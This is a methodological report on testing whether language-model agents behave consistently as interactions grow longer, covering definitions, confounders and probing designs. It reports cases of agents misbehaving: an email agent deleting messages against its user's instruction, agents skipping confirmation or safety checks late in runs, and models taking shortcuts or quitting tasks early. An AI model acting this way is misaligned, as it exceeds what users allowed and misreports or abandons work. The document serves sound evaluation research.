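# Testing whether an AI agent's policy stays the same as an interaction grows longer

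## What a stationary policy is

Suppose an AI agent is told to clear out a company's shared drive and to ask before deleting anything. At step 5 it finds an old spreadsheet and asks the user whether to delete it. At step 500 it finds a similar spreadsheet and deletes it without asking. The change could have several causes. The user may have approved sixty deletions in a row, which the agent might reasonably take as standing permission. The software that runs the agent may have removed the original instruction from the agent's context to save space. Or the agent may ask less often in long runs, regardless of what happens in them.

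An agent has a stationary policy if it responds to the same situation in the same way however long it has been running. Testing for stationarity mostly means distinguishing changes in behavior caused by the length of the interaction itself from changes with other causes.

### Policy, history and step

The agents in this report are language models working in a loop. The model writes text, which may include a command to a tool, such as "open this file". The software around the model runs the command and adds the result to the text, and the model writes its next output from the longer text. A step is one action by the agent and the response to it; in a chat, a step is one turn. The history is everything in the agent's context at a given moment: instructions, messages, its own outputs and tool results. It must fit in the context window, which is the most text the model can take in at once, counting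 the reply it is writing. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* gives a limit of one million tokens for most of the company's current models.

A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action an agent may take, given what it has in front of it. The notation comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) writes the history at step t as a sequence of observations o, actions a and rewards r,

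hₜ = (o₀, a₀, r₀, …, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, oₜ),

and the policy π as a map from histories to probability distributions over actions. For a language model the map has three parts, which *Belief-State Engine* (2026) sets out. One function turns the history into a string of tokens, the model samples a continuation of that string, and a parser extracts an action from the continuation. Scratchpads and reflection prompts alter the first part or the last, and the whole remains a map from histories to action probabilities. The policy therefore belongs to the model together with its prompt template, memory scheme and parser. Two products built on the same model can have different policies.

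A policy gives each possible action a probability, so one deletion made without asking first at step 500 is little evidence that the policy has changed. The agent might also have deleted without asking one time in fifty at step 5.

The policy is stationary if, for every step t, every action a and every situation s,

πₜ(a | s) = π(a | s).

The left side is the probability of taking action a in situation s at step t, and the right side does not depend on t. In textbook reinforcement learning, s is the state of the environment. Here it is a situation summary, meaning the features of the history that the evaluator holds fixed (the next section covers how to choose them). For a language-model agent, s cannot usefully be the whole history, because a 500-step history never equals a five-step one and there would be nothing to compare. In the shared-drive example, s might be "an old file, an instruction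 to ask first, no standing permission", and the hypothesis is that the probability of asking is the same at step 5 and step 500.

### Other things called stationary

Statisticians call a time series stationary when its joint distribution does not change over time, so a late stretch of the series has the same distribution as an equally long early stretch. The log of an agent's actions rarely has this property, even if the agent's policy is stationary. A coding agent, for example, reads files first and runs tests later because its situation changes. This is one reason evaluators need to be careful when they apply time-series tests to a single long run.

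An environment is stationary when a given action in a given state always has the same chances of leading to each next state and reward. Much reinforcement learning research assumes this, as *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, and methods that rely on the assumption may fail when it does not hold. If a company redesigns its website's login page in the second week of a deployment, an agent may start failing there even though its policy has not changed.

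A stationary policy is most likely to be confused with unchanged weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. *Agentic Environment Engineering* even identifies the policy of a language-model agent with the model's parameters. In most deployments the weights stay fixed during a run, but this does not guarantee a stationary policy. Fixed weights, together with the surrounding software, fix the map from complete histories to actions, and that map may give different answers for a short history and a long one with the same relevant content. Conversely, a provider can replace the weights between Monday and Thursday, so that behaviour differs between those days although no single run shows any change from its first step to its last.

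### When a policy ought to change with time

If a task has a fixed end, the best action may depend on how many steps remain, so the correct policy can be one that depends on time. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes non-stationary policies as useful for this finite-horizon case and uses stationary ones elsewhere.

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) built several small worlds to study the problem. One is a grid with a goal worth 50 points in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. The agent loses a point for each move and nothing for standing still, and the episode ends after three steps. Which goal the agent should pursue depends on the time available. If it starts beside the smaller goal and can't reach the larger one in three steps, it should take the 20 points. Without the time limit,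 it should cross the grid from the same cell for the 50. An agent that can't reach either goal in three steps should stay where it is, because moving would only lose points.

Pardo and colleagues note that the best policy for the three-step version of the grid needs no information about time, so the grid does not quite prove that behaviour has to change within a run. An agent three moves from a goal with two steps left should stand still, but an agent that has played well from the start is never in that situation, so a rule based on position alone does just as well.

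Their Queue of Cars is a cleaner example. A car sits in a slow queue, nine slots from an exit, and the agent earns one point if it reaches the exit in time. Staying in the queue moves the car forward one slot with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward one slot with probability 0.8 but has a 0.1 chance of a crash, which ends the episode. We assume that the car stays where it is in the remaining 0.1 of cases. If the car is one slot from the exit with one step left, overtaking is better, because it succeeds with probability 0.8 rather than 0.5. With two steps left, staying first and overtaking only if needed succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90. Overtaking at once, and again if the first attempt neither succeeds nor crashes, succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. The best action therefore depends on how many steps are left, even when the car is in the same position.

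Pardo and colleagues propose fixing this by giving the agent the remaining time as part of its input. If s includes both the position and the number of steps left, the driver's policy is stationary again, with one best action for each combination. So whether the same behaviour counts as stationary depends on what s contains.

A deadline usually does little to justify a change in policy during a long run, because its effect tends to be concentrated near the end. *Time-ordered free energy in correlated quantum systems* (2026), a physics paper that uses the same mathematics, divides the optimal policy for a finite task into a stationary phase and a non-stationary phase close to the end. The non-stationary phase disappears when the horizon is infinite. A change between steps 5 and 500 of a 10,000-step job is therefore harder to justify by the time left than a change in the last ten steps. The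 change in the shared drive example is even harder to justify this way, because an instruction to ask before deleting still applies when time runs short.

A policy that suits one time limit can also be wrong for a longer run. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to travel as far as possible in 300 steps, and it learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. If the simulation had continued, the robot would have fallen over.

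### How length reaches a model with fixed weights

By default a language model receives no step counter, but there are exceptions that an evaluator should look for first. Anthropic's documentation says that two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, automatically receive an update on their remaining tokens after each tool call. On most of the newer models, developers can switch on a beta feature, described in Anthropic's *Task budgets*, that inserts a running countdown of tokens so that the model can pace its work and finish in an orderly way. The developer may therefore want the model's behaviour to change under such a countdown.

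Even without a counter, a model receives information about length through token positions. Transformers, the standard design for language models, use an operation called attention to combine information from different tokens. Attention does not account for token order by itself, so designers add position information. *Language Modeling with Learned Meta-Tokens* (2025) describes two common ways to do this. Absolute encodings add a different vector at each position, and rotary encodings rotate parts of a token's representation by an angle proportional to its position.

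A model can learn token positions even without these encodings. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with no position encodings. They then trained a small classifier to predict each token's position from the largest model's internal activations. The classifier did no better than chance at the first layer, but by the middle layers it did about as well as on a model with learned position encodings. Haviv and colleagues conjecture that, because each token can attend only to the tokens before it, the model in effect counts those tokens to work out its position. The sequences were only 1,024 tokens long and the estimates became less precise towards the end, so the experiment does not show that a model can identify its position precisely at token 400,000.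 However, a rough estimate of whether it is early or late in the interaction would be enough to make a model's behaviour depend on length.

The text carries the same information more visibly. Chat software marks the start of each turn, and the markers pile up as the conversation goes on. A model could count them, or could respond differently to text that looks like a long transcript. Models do learn to count from text when it helps them predict the next token. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line to predict where the line will break. Counting characters in a line is a far smaller task than counting turns over a day's work, and the finding shows only that such a count is possible.

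The amount of text matters too. The attention weights at each point add up to one, so any weight given to new tokens leaves less for the old ones. *LaPA²* (2025) analyses the simplest case, in which all tokens have the same expected attention score. A passage of fixed length then receives a share equal to its length divided by the total length of the context. An instruction of 200 tokens would get 10% of the attention in a context of 2,000 tokens and 0.1% in a context of 200,000. Real models score tokens very unequally, so an important instruction may keep a much larger share.

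In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the dilution directly in a small model they trained to pick the document that answers a query. As they added documents, the right document's share of one layer's output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. On one set of search queries, accuracy fell from 95.8% at about 45,000 tokens to 0.2% near a million. Growing position numbers cannot be the cause, because the design restarted them at every document and kept the query at a fixed position. This is an extreme case, though, because the added documents were competitors for the right answer and the largest collections were about forty times the size of those in training. Rescaling the attention scores according to length and restricting how many documents some layers attended to brought accuracy back up to 20.0%, about the level of a conventional search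 model.

A longer interaction can also change an agent's behavior by causing the software around the model to alter the history. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent built with the tool OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue wrote that its size triggered compaction, in which software replaces earlier parts of the history with a summary, and that her instruction was lost in the process. The agent began deleting her email. If she is right about the cause, an agent with a stationary policy could have done the same, because the history no longer contained her instruction.

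### Short tests and long deployments

Stationarity matters to evaluators because they mostly test agents in short interactions. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two tests of agent security, run for one to three turns, while agents in commercial use run for tens or hundreds. In *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026), a single robot task is one conversation of hundreds of steps. By the time the arm nears the obstacle it must avoid, the conversation contains tens of thousands of tokens, and the safety constraint is near the beginning. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, a guide for software developers, covers tasks that take days or weeks, and Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) covers agents that run indefinitely across many sessions.

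Long runs were still uncommon at the start of 2026. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that its coding agent, Claude Code, typically worked for about 45 seconds before stopping. The longest one in a thousand of these runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A short test may represent the typical run quite well but provide little evidence about the runs in which people leave an agent alone for longest.

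Longer tests find more failures. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tested agents on the same 180 scenarios with a limit of four turns and again with a limit of ten. The share of unsafe runs rose from 62.9% to 80.0% in the "long-horizon instability" risk category, stayed at 62.9% for "objective drift", and rose from 30.9% to 35.5% across the other fourteen categories together. The four-turn version evidently missed some failures, but the rise does not show that the agents' policies changed during the runs, since ten turns give more chances to fail than four. An agent with a constant risk of failure on every turn and a 62.9% chance of failing within four turns would fail within ten about 92% of the time if every run used all its turns, which is more than the 80.0% observed for long-horizon instability.

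## Stating what would count as a change with length

An evaluator can test whether an agent's policy changes with length only after deciding which differences between histories to ignore. If the weights and software are fixed, the map from complete histories to actions never changes, and histories of different lengths are never identical, so there is no complete history on which to compare the policy at two lengths.

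The situation summary records that decision. Let φ be the rule that reduces a history h to a summary s. The quantity to estimate is the difference in the probability of an action a between two depths, t₁ and t₂, with the summary held fixed:

Δ(a, s) = P(a | φ(h) = s, depth t₂) − P(a | φ(h) = s, depth t₁).

The policy is stationary relative to φ if Δ is zero for every action, every value of the summary and every pair of depths. Each of the two probabilities is an average over the many histories that share a summary:

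P(a | s, t) = Σₕ π(a | h) · P(h | s, t).

The policy π has no subscript t because the model is frozen. Depth affects only the second factor, the mix of histories that reach step t with summary s. So if Δ is not zero, the histories at the two depths must differ in something that φ leaves out and the agent responds to. That could be length itself or content the evaluator forgot to include.

### A falling rate with no effect of step number

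Suppose an agent asks for confirmation before 90% of risky actions if it has seen no error in the run, and before 50% if it has. These rates are the same at every step. The share of runs in which the agent has seen an error rises from 10% at step 10 to 60% at step 100.

| | Step 10 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation rate, no error seen | 90% | 90% |
| Confirmation rate, error seen | 50% | 50% |
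| Share of runs that have seen an error | 10% | 60% |
| Confirmation rate, all runs | 86% | 66% |

The overall confirmation rate is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86% at step 10 and 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50% = 66% at step 100. A plot of confirmation against step number would show this 20-point fall, and with enough runs it would be significant in a chi-square test. But if the summary includes whether the agent has seen an error, Δ is zero both for runs with an error and for runs without one. The share of runs with an error can grow this way even if the risk per step is constant. A risk that gives 10% of runs an error by step 10 would give 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, an error by step 100.

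The fall still matters to the user, who faces unconfirmed risky actions 34% of the time instead of 14%. But the remedy would be to change how the agent reacts to errors, because shortening the context would not help if the error stayed in it.

A changing mix of situations can also hide a real length effect. Suppose that at step 10 an agent confirms 90% of risky actions if the user has recently reminded it to and 60% otherwise, and that both rates are 18 points lower by step 100. If the share of runs with a recent reminder rises from 20% to 80% over the same period, the overall rate is 66% at both steps.

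If a long context causes the agent to make more mistakes, and those mistakes cause it to confirm less often, Δ leaves out that effect of length because it holds errors fixed. An evaluator who wants to know how often long runs go wrong should therefore report the overall rates as well.

### Choosing the situation summary

A summary that is too coarse creates a false appearance of change, as leaving out the errors did in the example above. Pardo and colleagues describe a similar problem for learning agents, called state aliasing, in which different states look identical to the agent. In one of their illustrations, an agent that can't see the time remaining stays in its starting position for a whole episode of T steps. To that agent, the position seems to end the episode with probability 1/T at each step. An agent that always moves away at once would estimate that probability as zero. The estimates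 differ only because the agents behave differently, since both have the same deadline. An evaluator using a coarse summary has the same problem because the average depends on which histories the agent's behaviour produces.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In ten-round games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always in round 1 and 56.9% of the time in round 10. The prompt listed all earlier moves, and some opponents followed fixed strategies such as always defecting, so by round 10 the model had often seen defections. The decline may therefore be a response to its opponents rather than a change in policy. Affonso also calculated how often each model cooperated after the opponent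 had cooperated and after the opponent had defected. Comparing those two rates between early and late rounds would test stationarity better, using the opponent's last move as the summary of the history.

If the summary is too detailed, too few histories at different depths will match for the evaluator to compare them. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible summaries, so 2,000 runs would provide about two observations per summary at each depth. Features that accumulate make matching even harder. If the summary counts the user's approvals, a history with sixty approvals at step 500 has no counterpart at step 5. If it includes the step number, no summary can occur at two different depths, so no result could count against stationarity. The evaluator can often replace a count with the fact that matters, such as "the user has given standing permission" or "there was an error in the last ten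 steps".

It is harder to decide whether the influence of the agent's own past behaviour counts as an effect of length. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test of chatbot behaviours linked to users' delusions, normally gives the chatbot up to twenty messages of a conversation. A further experiment added earlier messages from the same conversation and measured whether each behaviour became more common. The chatbot might simply continue a behaviour already present in those messages, so the researchers also fitted a model that included both the depth of the context and how often the behaviour had appeared in the chatbot's previous turns. Without adjusting for previous behaviour, imitation would look like a length effect, but the adjustment may make the estimate for depth too low, because length could have caused the behaviour to start. It is safest to report the estimate with and without this adjustment.

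The evaluator should decide what goes in the summary before seeing the results, and should include anything that would justify acting differently. For the shared drive, a complete hypothesis might be: "Given an old file, an instruction to ask first that is still in the context, no standing permission and no earlier error, the probability of asking at step 500 is within five percentage points of the probability at step 5." The five-point margin is based on a judgement about how large a change would matter. The hypothesis must also name the tasks and users the runs come from, because other tasks would produce different histories with the same summary.

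### Four clocks

The hypothesis above measures length in steps. Behaviour could instead change with the number of tokens in the context, steps remaining or days in deployment. These often change together, but an evaluator can separate them.

Step counts and token counts can give different measures of length when steps vary in size. An agent that runs a hundred short commands may have less text in its context than one that reads ten long reports. The two measures differ further when the software compacts the history. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) compared compaction by the software with compaction by the model itself. The software compacted the history when the context was 80% full, keeping the initial instructions and the ten most recent events. When the models made the decision, GPT-6.1 Sol's compactions typically shrank the context to less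 than a third of its size. After a compaction, the step count keeps rising, while the token count restarts from a lower level. If behaviour returns to its early pattern at that point, the token count is a better candidate than the step count for explaining the change, although compaction also alters the content of the context.

A length given in tokens also depends on which tokens are counted. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) uses a prompt that shows the agent after every step how many tokens it has left. This budget covers the agent's own reasoning and code but not the task description or the environment's replies. An agent's context could therefore fill with long replies from the environment while most of its budget remains.

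### Elapsed steps and steps remaining

If every run has the same known length, the number of steps remaining can be calculated from the number elapsed, and vice versa. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with their Last Moment problem. The agent starts in a safe state, where it can stay and earn nothing or jump to a second state and earn one point. It cannot leave the second state and loses a point at every further step there, so the best policy is to wait until the final step and then jump. If the time limit never varies, the agent can time the jump by counting steps from the start. An observer could not tell whether it was counting up from the start or down to the end unless the limit changed.

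Affonso's games have this limitation because round 10 was always the last. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in every round up to the ninth, and never in the tenth. The obvious explanation is that the opponent could no longer retaliate, and results from games with a hidden end support it. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), the prompt gave the current round number but did not reveal that the game would stop after round 15. Average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through the final round. The two experiments differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a single experiment that varied only whether the end was announced.

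Ending the game at random is another way to separate the number of rounds played from the number left. If each round has the same chance p of being the last, the expected number of rounds left, counting the current one, is always 1/p. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) used chances of 10%, 25% and 75%, which correspond to 10, 4 and 1.3 expected rounds. After an opponent had exploited it, a Gemini model returned to cooperation 3.4% of the time when the chance of ending was 10% and 1.7% of the time when it was 25%. At 75% it always defected. An OpenAI model changed in the opposite direction, becoming more forgiving as the chance rose from 10% to 25%.

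If an agent's task is fixed, the evaluator can vary when the agent is told the interaction will end, and measure its behaviour by giving it the same probe (a standard question or task) at chosen steps.

| Announced end | Step of the probe | Steps remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Step 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Step 200 | 40 | 160 |
| Step 200 | 190 | 10 |

The two probes at step 40 have the same number of elapsed steps, so a difference between them suggests that the announced end affects the agent's behavior. The two probes with ten steps remaining show what happens when the number of elapsed steps changes. However, an agent that expects to finish at step 50 may work differently from the beginning, which would also change its history at step 40. To avoid this, the evaluator can copy one 40-step history and change only the number in the announcement.

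Cognition made a change of this kind in 2025, though to fix a problem rather than to run an experiment. When it adopted Claude Sonnet 4.5 for its coding agent, Devin, it noticed unexpected behaviour in how the model managed its context window. According to fischerafael's post *The model that learned to worry*, the model took shortcuts and finished tasks early when it seemed to be near the end of its window, and it consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left. Cognition switched on a version with a one-million-token window but capped actual use at 200,000 tokens. This made the model's nominal window much larger without increasing the amount of text it could accumulate.

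If the early finishes stopped for that reason, the model's belief about where its context would end caused them, rather than the number of tokens already in it. The account gives no rates and no comparison group. Still, Anthropic observed the same behaviour in its own tests and found that compaction did not solve the problem for Sonnet 4.5, while clearing the context and handing the work to a fresh agent did. Compaction also reduces the number of tokens in the context, so this is further evidence that the current token count is not the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the behaviour was gone when the company ran the same software with Claude Opus 4.5, so a result about one model's sensitivity to its limit may not hold for the next.

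In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) more systematically studied the behaviour that Cognition had named "context anxiety". They gave six models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. Some models gave up and wrote that the solution would not fit, although it was well within their limits. When a model expressed this worry, accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower, after adjusting for the model and the number of disks. The models also overestimated the number of tokens they had used by about 24% in these cases and underestimated it by 19% in the others. But Igbinedion and colleagues did not vary the announced limit, and they asked for the estimates only after each answer was finished. The results therefore show that giving up is associated with overestimation, but not whether changing the limit a model believes it has would change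 the behaviour.

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) provides the most direct test of an announcement. Pairs of agents negotiated a job offer against a deadline of four to six minutes. All learned the total time at the start, and half also received the remaining time at every turn. With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, these updates raised the number of deals from 12 to 97 per 300 negotiations. When the limit was a number of turns instead of minutes, the same model reached a deal at least 98% of the time, so it was able to negotiate.

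In another version of the experiment, Sehgal and colleagues replaced the countdown with a repeated line that the deadline was approaching and the agent should act with urgency. This line contained no information about the time left, but it produced even more deals than the countdown. An evaluator who adds a countdown to some runs and nothing to others could therefore mistake the effect of an urgent message for an effect of time. The evaluator can avoid this by using the same sentence in every run and changing only the number.

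Even an unobtrusive display of context usage can affect a model's behavior. Devoto and colleagues gave models the same tasks with context budgets from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. In the runs where models managed their own context, they also saw a live display of how much they had used. A context of 24,000 tokens would appear as 75% full with a budget of 32,000 and about 5% full with the largest budget. At a budget of 64,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 usually responded to the first warning that space was running out by giving a final answer, while the other three models mostly compacted their history and continued. The study did not isolate the effect of the display, because the budgets were real limits and the software could delete old events when a model exceeded them.

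The number of steps remaining may matter most for safety when checks take time. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) lists a shrinking step budget among the pressures that can lead an agent to skip verification. An evaluator who only tests agents with plenty of steps left would miss this, no matter how many steps the agents had already taken.

### Days in deployment

An agent that keeps notes or memory between sessions may behave differently after three months than on its first day. For any deployment,

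age = calendar date − start date.

If the evaluator follows a single deployment, its age and the calendar date advance together, so collecting more data from it cannot separate their effects. If the agent asks for confirmation less often each month, the cause could be its accumulated notes, but it could also be that its users have become busier or that the provider has silently updated the model.

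Demographers call the general version the age-period-cohort problem. If 70-year-olds vote more often than 30-year-olds in a survey from 2020, the reason might be their age or something about the generation born in 1950. Following one generation for forty years removes the differences between generations, but then age and historical period change together. The difficulty is arithmetical. Suppose a behaviour depends on all three quantities through the straight-line formula

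y = α · age + β · period + γ · cohort,

where cohort is the date of birth. Because age − period + cohort = 0, adding any number k to α and γ and subtracting it from β gives exactly the same predictions. The data cannot determine which set of slopes is correct.

The same structure applies when the agent is told how many steps the job will take, since that total equals elapsed steps plus remaining steps. The two probes at step 40 in the table therefore differ in both steps remaining and the total size of the job.

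In deployments, staggered starts help separate the effects of age and calendar date. An evaluator could start copies of an agent on 1 March, 1 April and 1 May and test them all on 1 June, when they are 92, 61 and 31 days old. Because the test date is the same, any difference between the copies must come from their age or start date. Testing each copy when it is 31 days old holds age fixed instead. If all the copies change on the same day regardless of age, the cause is probably something that happened that day.

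Even with staggered start dates, a steady trend with age can look like a steady trend across start dates, so the evaluator needs an assumption to choose between them. This assumption is easier to justify for AI agents than in demography, because a demographer can't arrange for identical people to be born in different decades. If the copies start with the same weights, instructions, software and empty memory, and receive comparable work, there is little reason for the start date itself to matter. The assumption fails if each deployment keeps the model version that was current when it began.

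Calendar effects can appear even when no agent has been running for long. Sehgal and colleagues repeated their basic conditions in May 2026, several months after the original runs. When GPT-5.1-chat-latest saw the remaining time, 32.3% of negotiations ended in a deal in the original runs and 23.0% did in one of the later batches. With 300 negotiations in each, the gap is about two and a half times its standard error. Every negotiation began afresh, so the age of a deployment cannot explain the difference. They therefore compared each new condition only with control runs from the same batch.

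## Taking the same measurement at several depths

Testing the shared-drive hypothesis means showing the agent an old file at step 5 and a similar one at step 500, with the same situation summary both times. An ordinary run rarely supplies such a pair. The evaluator can create one as follows:

1. Choose a behaviour that shows in a single reply, such as asking before a deletion.
2. Write a probe that gives the agent an occasion for it.
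3. Choose the depths.
4. At each depth, fork the interaction by copying its full history, along with any files the agent can change.
5. Give the probe to the fork and record the answer. If the model samples its replies at random, repeat this on fresh forks.
6. Discard the forks and let the original continue.

*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called "snapshot-then-probe" to test whether coding assistants change their manner over long sessions. The researchers took 12 snapshots along one recorded session of 9,643 agent steps. They then asked the same 25 questions on forks from each snapshot, including one about the model's favourite programming language. A short preface told the model to set the coding task aside. The answers were never added to the session, so those at one snapshot could not affect those at later ones.

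A probe that stays in the transcript can affect later measurements. Suppose the evaluator asks at step 50 what the agent's instructions say about deletions, and the agent writes out the rule. At step 100, the agent may ask for confirmation more often because that recent copy is still in its context. With probes at ten depths, the last measurement comes after nine reminders. The number of reminders grows with depth, so the evaluator can't separate their effect from that of length. The agent may also repeat its earlier answers to stay consistent, which would hide a real change.

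The probe should put the agent in a situation where the policy applies. For example, to test whether an agent checks with the user before deleting files, the evaluator can ask it to clear a folder that contains an old spreadsheet and record whether it checks before deleting the spreadsheet. Asking the agent whether it checks would only test how it describes its policy.

The right depths depend on how quickly the behaviour might change. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) cut stored dialogues of just over 100 rounds at ten evenly spaced points, starting from no dialogue, so their first two measurements were about 11 rounds apart. This spacing can show a slow decline but not when an early change happened. In *Don't Ask* (2026), scores for four states in eight models, including wellbeing and focus, changed most between the first and second of ten turns.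 When turn 1 was left out of the analysis, the fall in focus shrank from 0.33 to 0.04 standard deviations and was no longer significant. It is therefore worth including several early depths, for example by measuring at steps 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, and checking whether a trend survives without the first. Ding and colleagues also placed snapshots just before and after compactions, where the history changes abruptly.

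### Live, replayed and prefilled histories

The history leading up to a probe can come from a live run, a recording, or the evaluator.

| | Realism | Cost | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live run | High: the agent wrote its own turns and its tools really responded | A full run for every history | Low: two runs rarely reach the same situation |
| Replayed transcript | Real events, but another model may have written the agent's turns | One reply per probe | Every model gets the same history, with whatever content it happens to have |
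| Prefilled history | Lowest: the evaluator has written or inserted some of the agent's turns | One reply per probe, plus the work of writing | High: the evaluator chooses the content at each depth |

OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* describes a way to forecast how often a new model will misbehave by replaying recent conversations. The company removes the older model's reply and has the new model write another. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using real conversations avoids most of the cues that let a model recognize a test. In a version that outsiders could copy, OpenAI used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and compared the results with rates in its own production traffic. It warned that older public conversations may not reveal failures that occur in current use.

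To study depth with this method, the evaluator should cut the same conversations at several points. Comparing conversations that ended at turn 3 with others that reached turn 50 would mix the effect of depth with differences between users and tasks.

Replay requires far fewer new replies than live testing. Suppose an evaluator wants to ask each of 500 test questions after 100 rounds of dialogue. Generating a fresh dialogue for every question would take 50,000 replies, not counting the answers. Luz de Araujo and colleagues instead generated 36 long dialogues per model and placed sections of them before their test questions. However, hundreds of answers may then share one history, and an oddity in that history affects them all.

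Agents that use tools are harder to replay. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes replays that feed the agent recorded tool outputs from replays that call the live systems again. Live systems may have changed since the recording. Recorded outputs avoid that problem, but there are none for calls the agent didn't make in the original run. Missing outputs matter less for a single probe, since the evaluator needs only the agent's next action.

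Prefilling can place a model in situations it would rarely reach by itself, but its response may reveal little about how it behaves in its own long runs. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models maximise profit in a stock-trading simulation while messages urged them to favour low emissions. Over 30 live steps, every model tested except GPT-4o-mini kept to the goal, apart from minor fluctuations. Newer models also took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, and two of them, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, generally moved further from the goal. A prefilled test alone would have made these two look unstable over 30 steps, though their own runs were stable. Replaying another model's transcript calls for the same caution. Ding and colleagues gave one Claude Code session to 23 models, and note that they have not tested whether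 each model drifts in its own sessions.

Models can sometimes tell that they did not write the earlier turns attributed to them. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that contradicted a model's usual preferences, such as a preference for blockbuster games over indie games. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of these insertions as foreign, depending on the method, and never disowned its own text. After a fabricated earlier turn, it returned to its usual preference in 28% of cases while still accepting the turn as its own. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) adds that a model's next output becomes less predictable when the inserted text departs from what the model was going to write, which is the kind of change in action probabilities that a stationarity test is designed to detect.

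A deep prefill contains more foreign text than a shallow one, so these reactions might grow with depth and look like a length effect. Even replaying a model's own words can introduce clues. Wang and colleagues found that their software had added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages while reloading them. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a sign of who had written the text, and removing them changed how often models denied writing it. An evaluator can check for this by forking a few live runs, reloading the same histories from storage, and comparing how the two versions answer the same probe. Any difference beyond sampling noise comes from the replay.

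### DriftBench and its neutral condition

Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, used live runs to test whether models keep to a research brief while a user asks them to improve a proposal. The benchmark, DriftBench, has 38 briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints and a list of banned moves. One brief requires a study of vaccine hesitancy and measles that excludes counties with fewer than 10,000 residents. Seven models worked on every brief twice in each of four conditions. Twelve of the 2,128 planned runs failed, and the other 2,116 were scored.

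In the single-shot condition, the model wrote its final proposal at once. The other conditions had six user turns, and in the sixth the user asked for a final proposal in the single-shot format. In turns 2 to 5 of the pressure condition, the user asked for a more novel idea, a clearer mechanism, one more component and a tighter causal story. In the neutral condition, the user wrote only "Continue." in those turns. The checkpointed condition was the same as the pressure condition, except that after turns 2 and 4 the model was also prompted to reflect on the brief. In every condition, the system prompt told the model to refuse any refinement that would violate a hard constraint, so the user's requests did not justify breaking one.

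Without the neutral condition, Kruthof could not have told whether a drop under pressure came from the requests or from the extra turns.

Judge models scored adherence to the hard constraints from 0 to 4. A score of 4 means the proposal fully respects all of them, 3 means it stretches one or handles it ambiguously, and 2 means it clearly violates one. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each judged all seven models in the single-shot and pressure conditions. The neutral runs were scored only in an earlier, mixed arrangement, in which GPT-5.4 judged Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus judged the other six models. The mixed single-shot and pressure figures below are averages calculated from Kruthof's results for each model.

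| Condition | Opus 4.6 judges all | GPT-5.4 judges all | Mixed judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-shot | 3.77 | 3.24 | 3.65 |
| Neutral | no score | no score | 3.66 |
| Pressure | 3.45 | 2.90 | 3.33 |

Kruthof's main results table lists the neutral score of 3.66 under the Opus single-shot score of 3.77, with a note that the judges differ. A reader who missed the note could attribute the 0.11-point drop to the extra turns alone. The drop disappears when both conditions use the same mix of judges. Almost all of the drop came from Sonnet's single-shot proposals, which averaged 3.87 with Opus as the judge and 3.05 with GPT-5.4.

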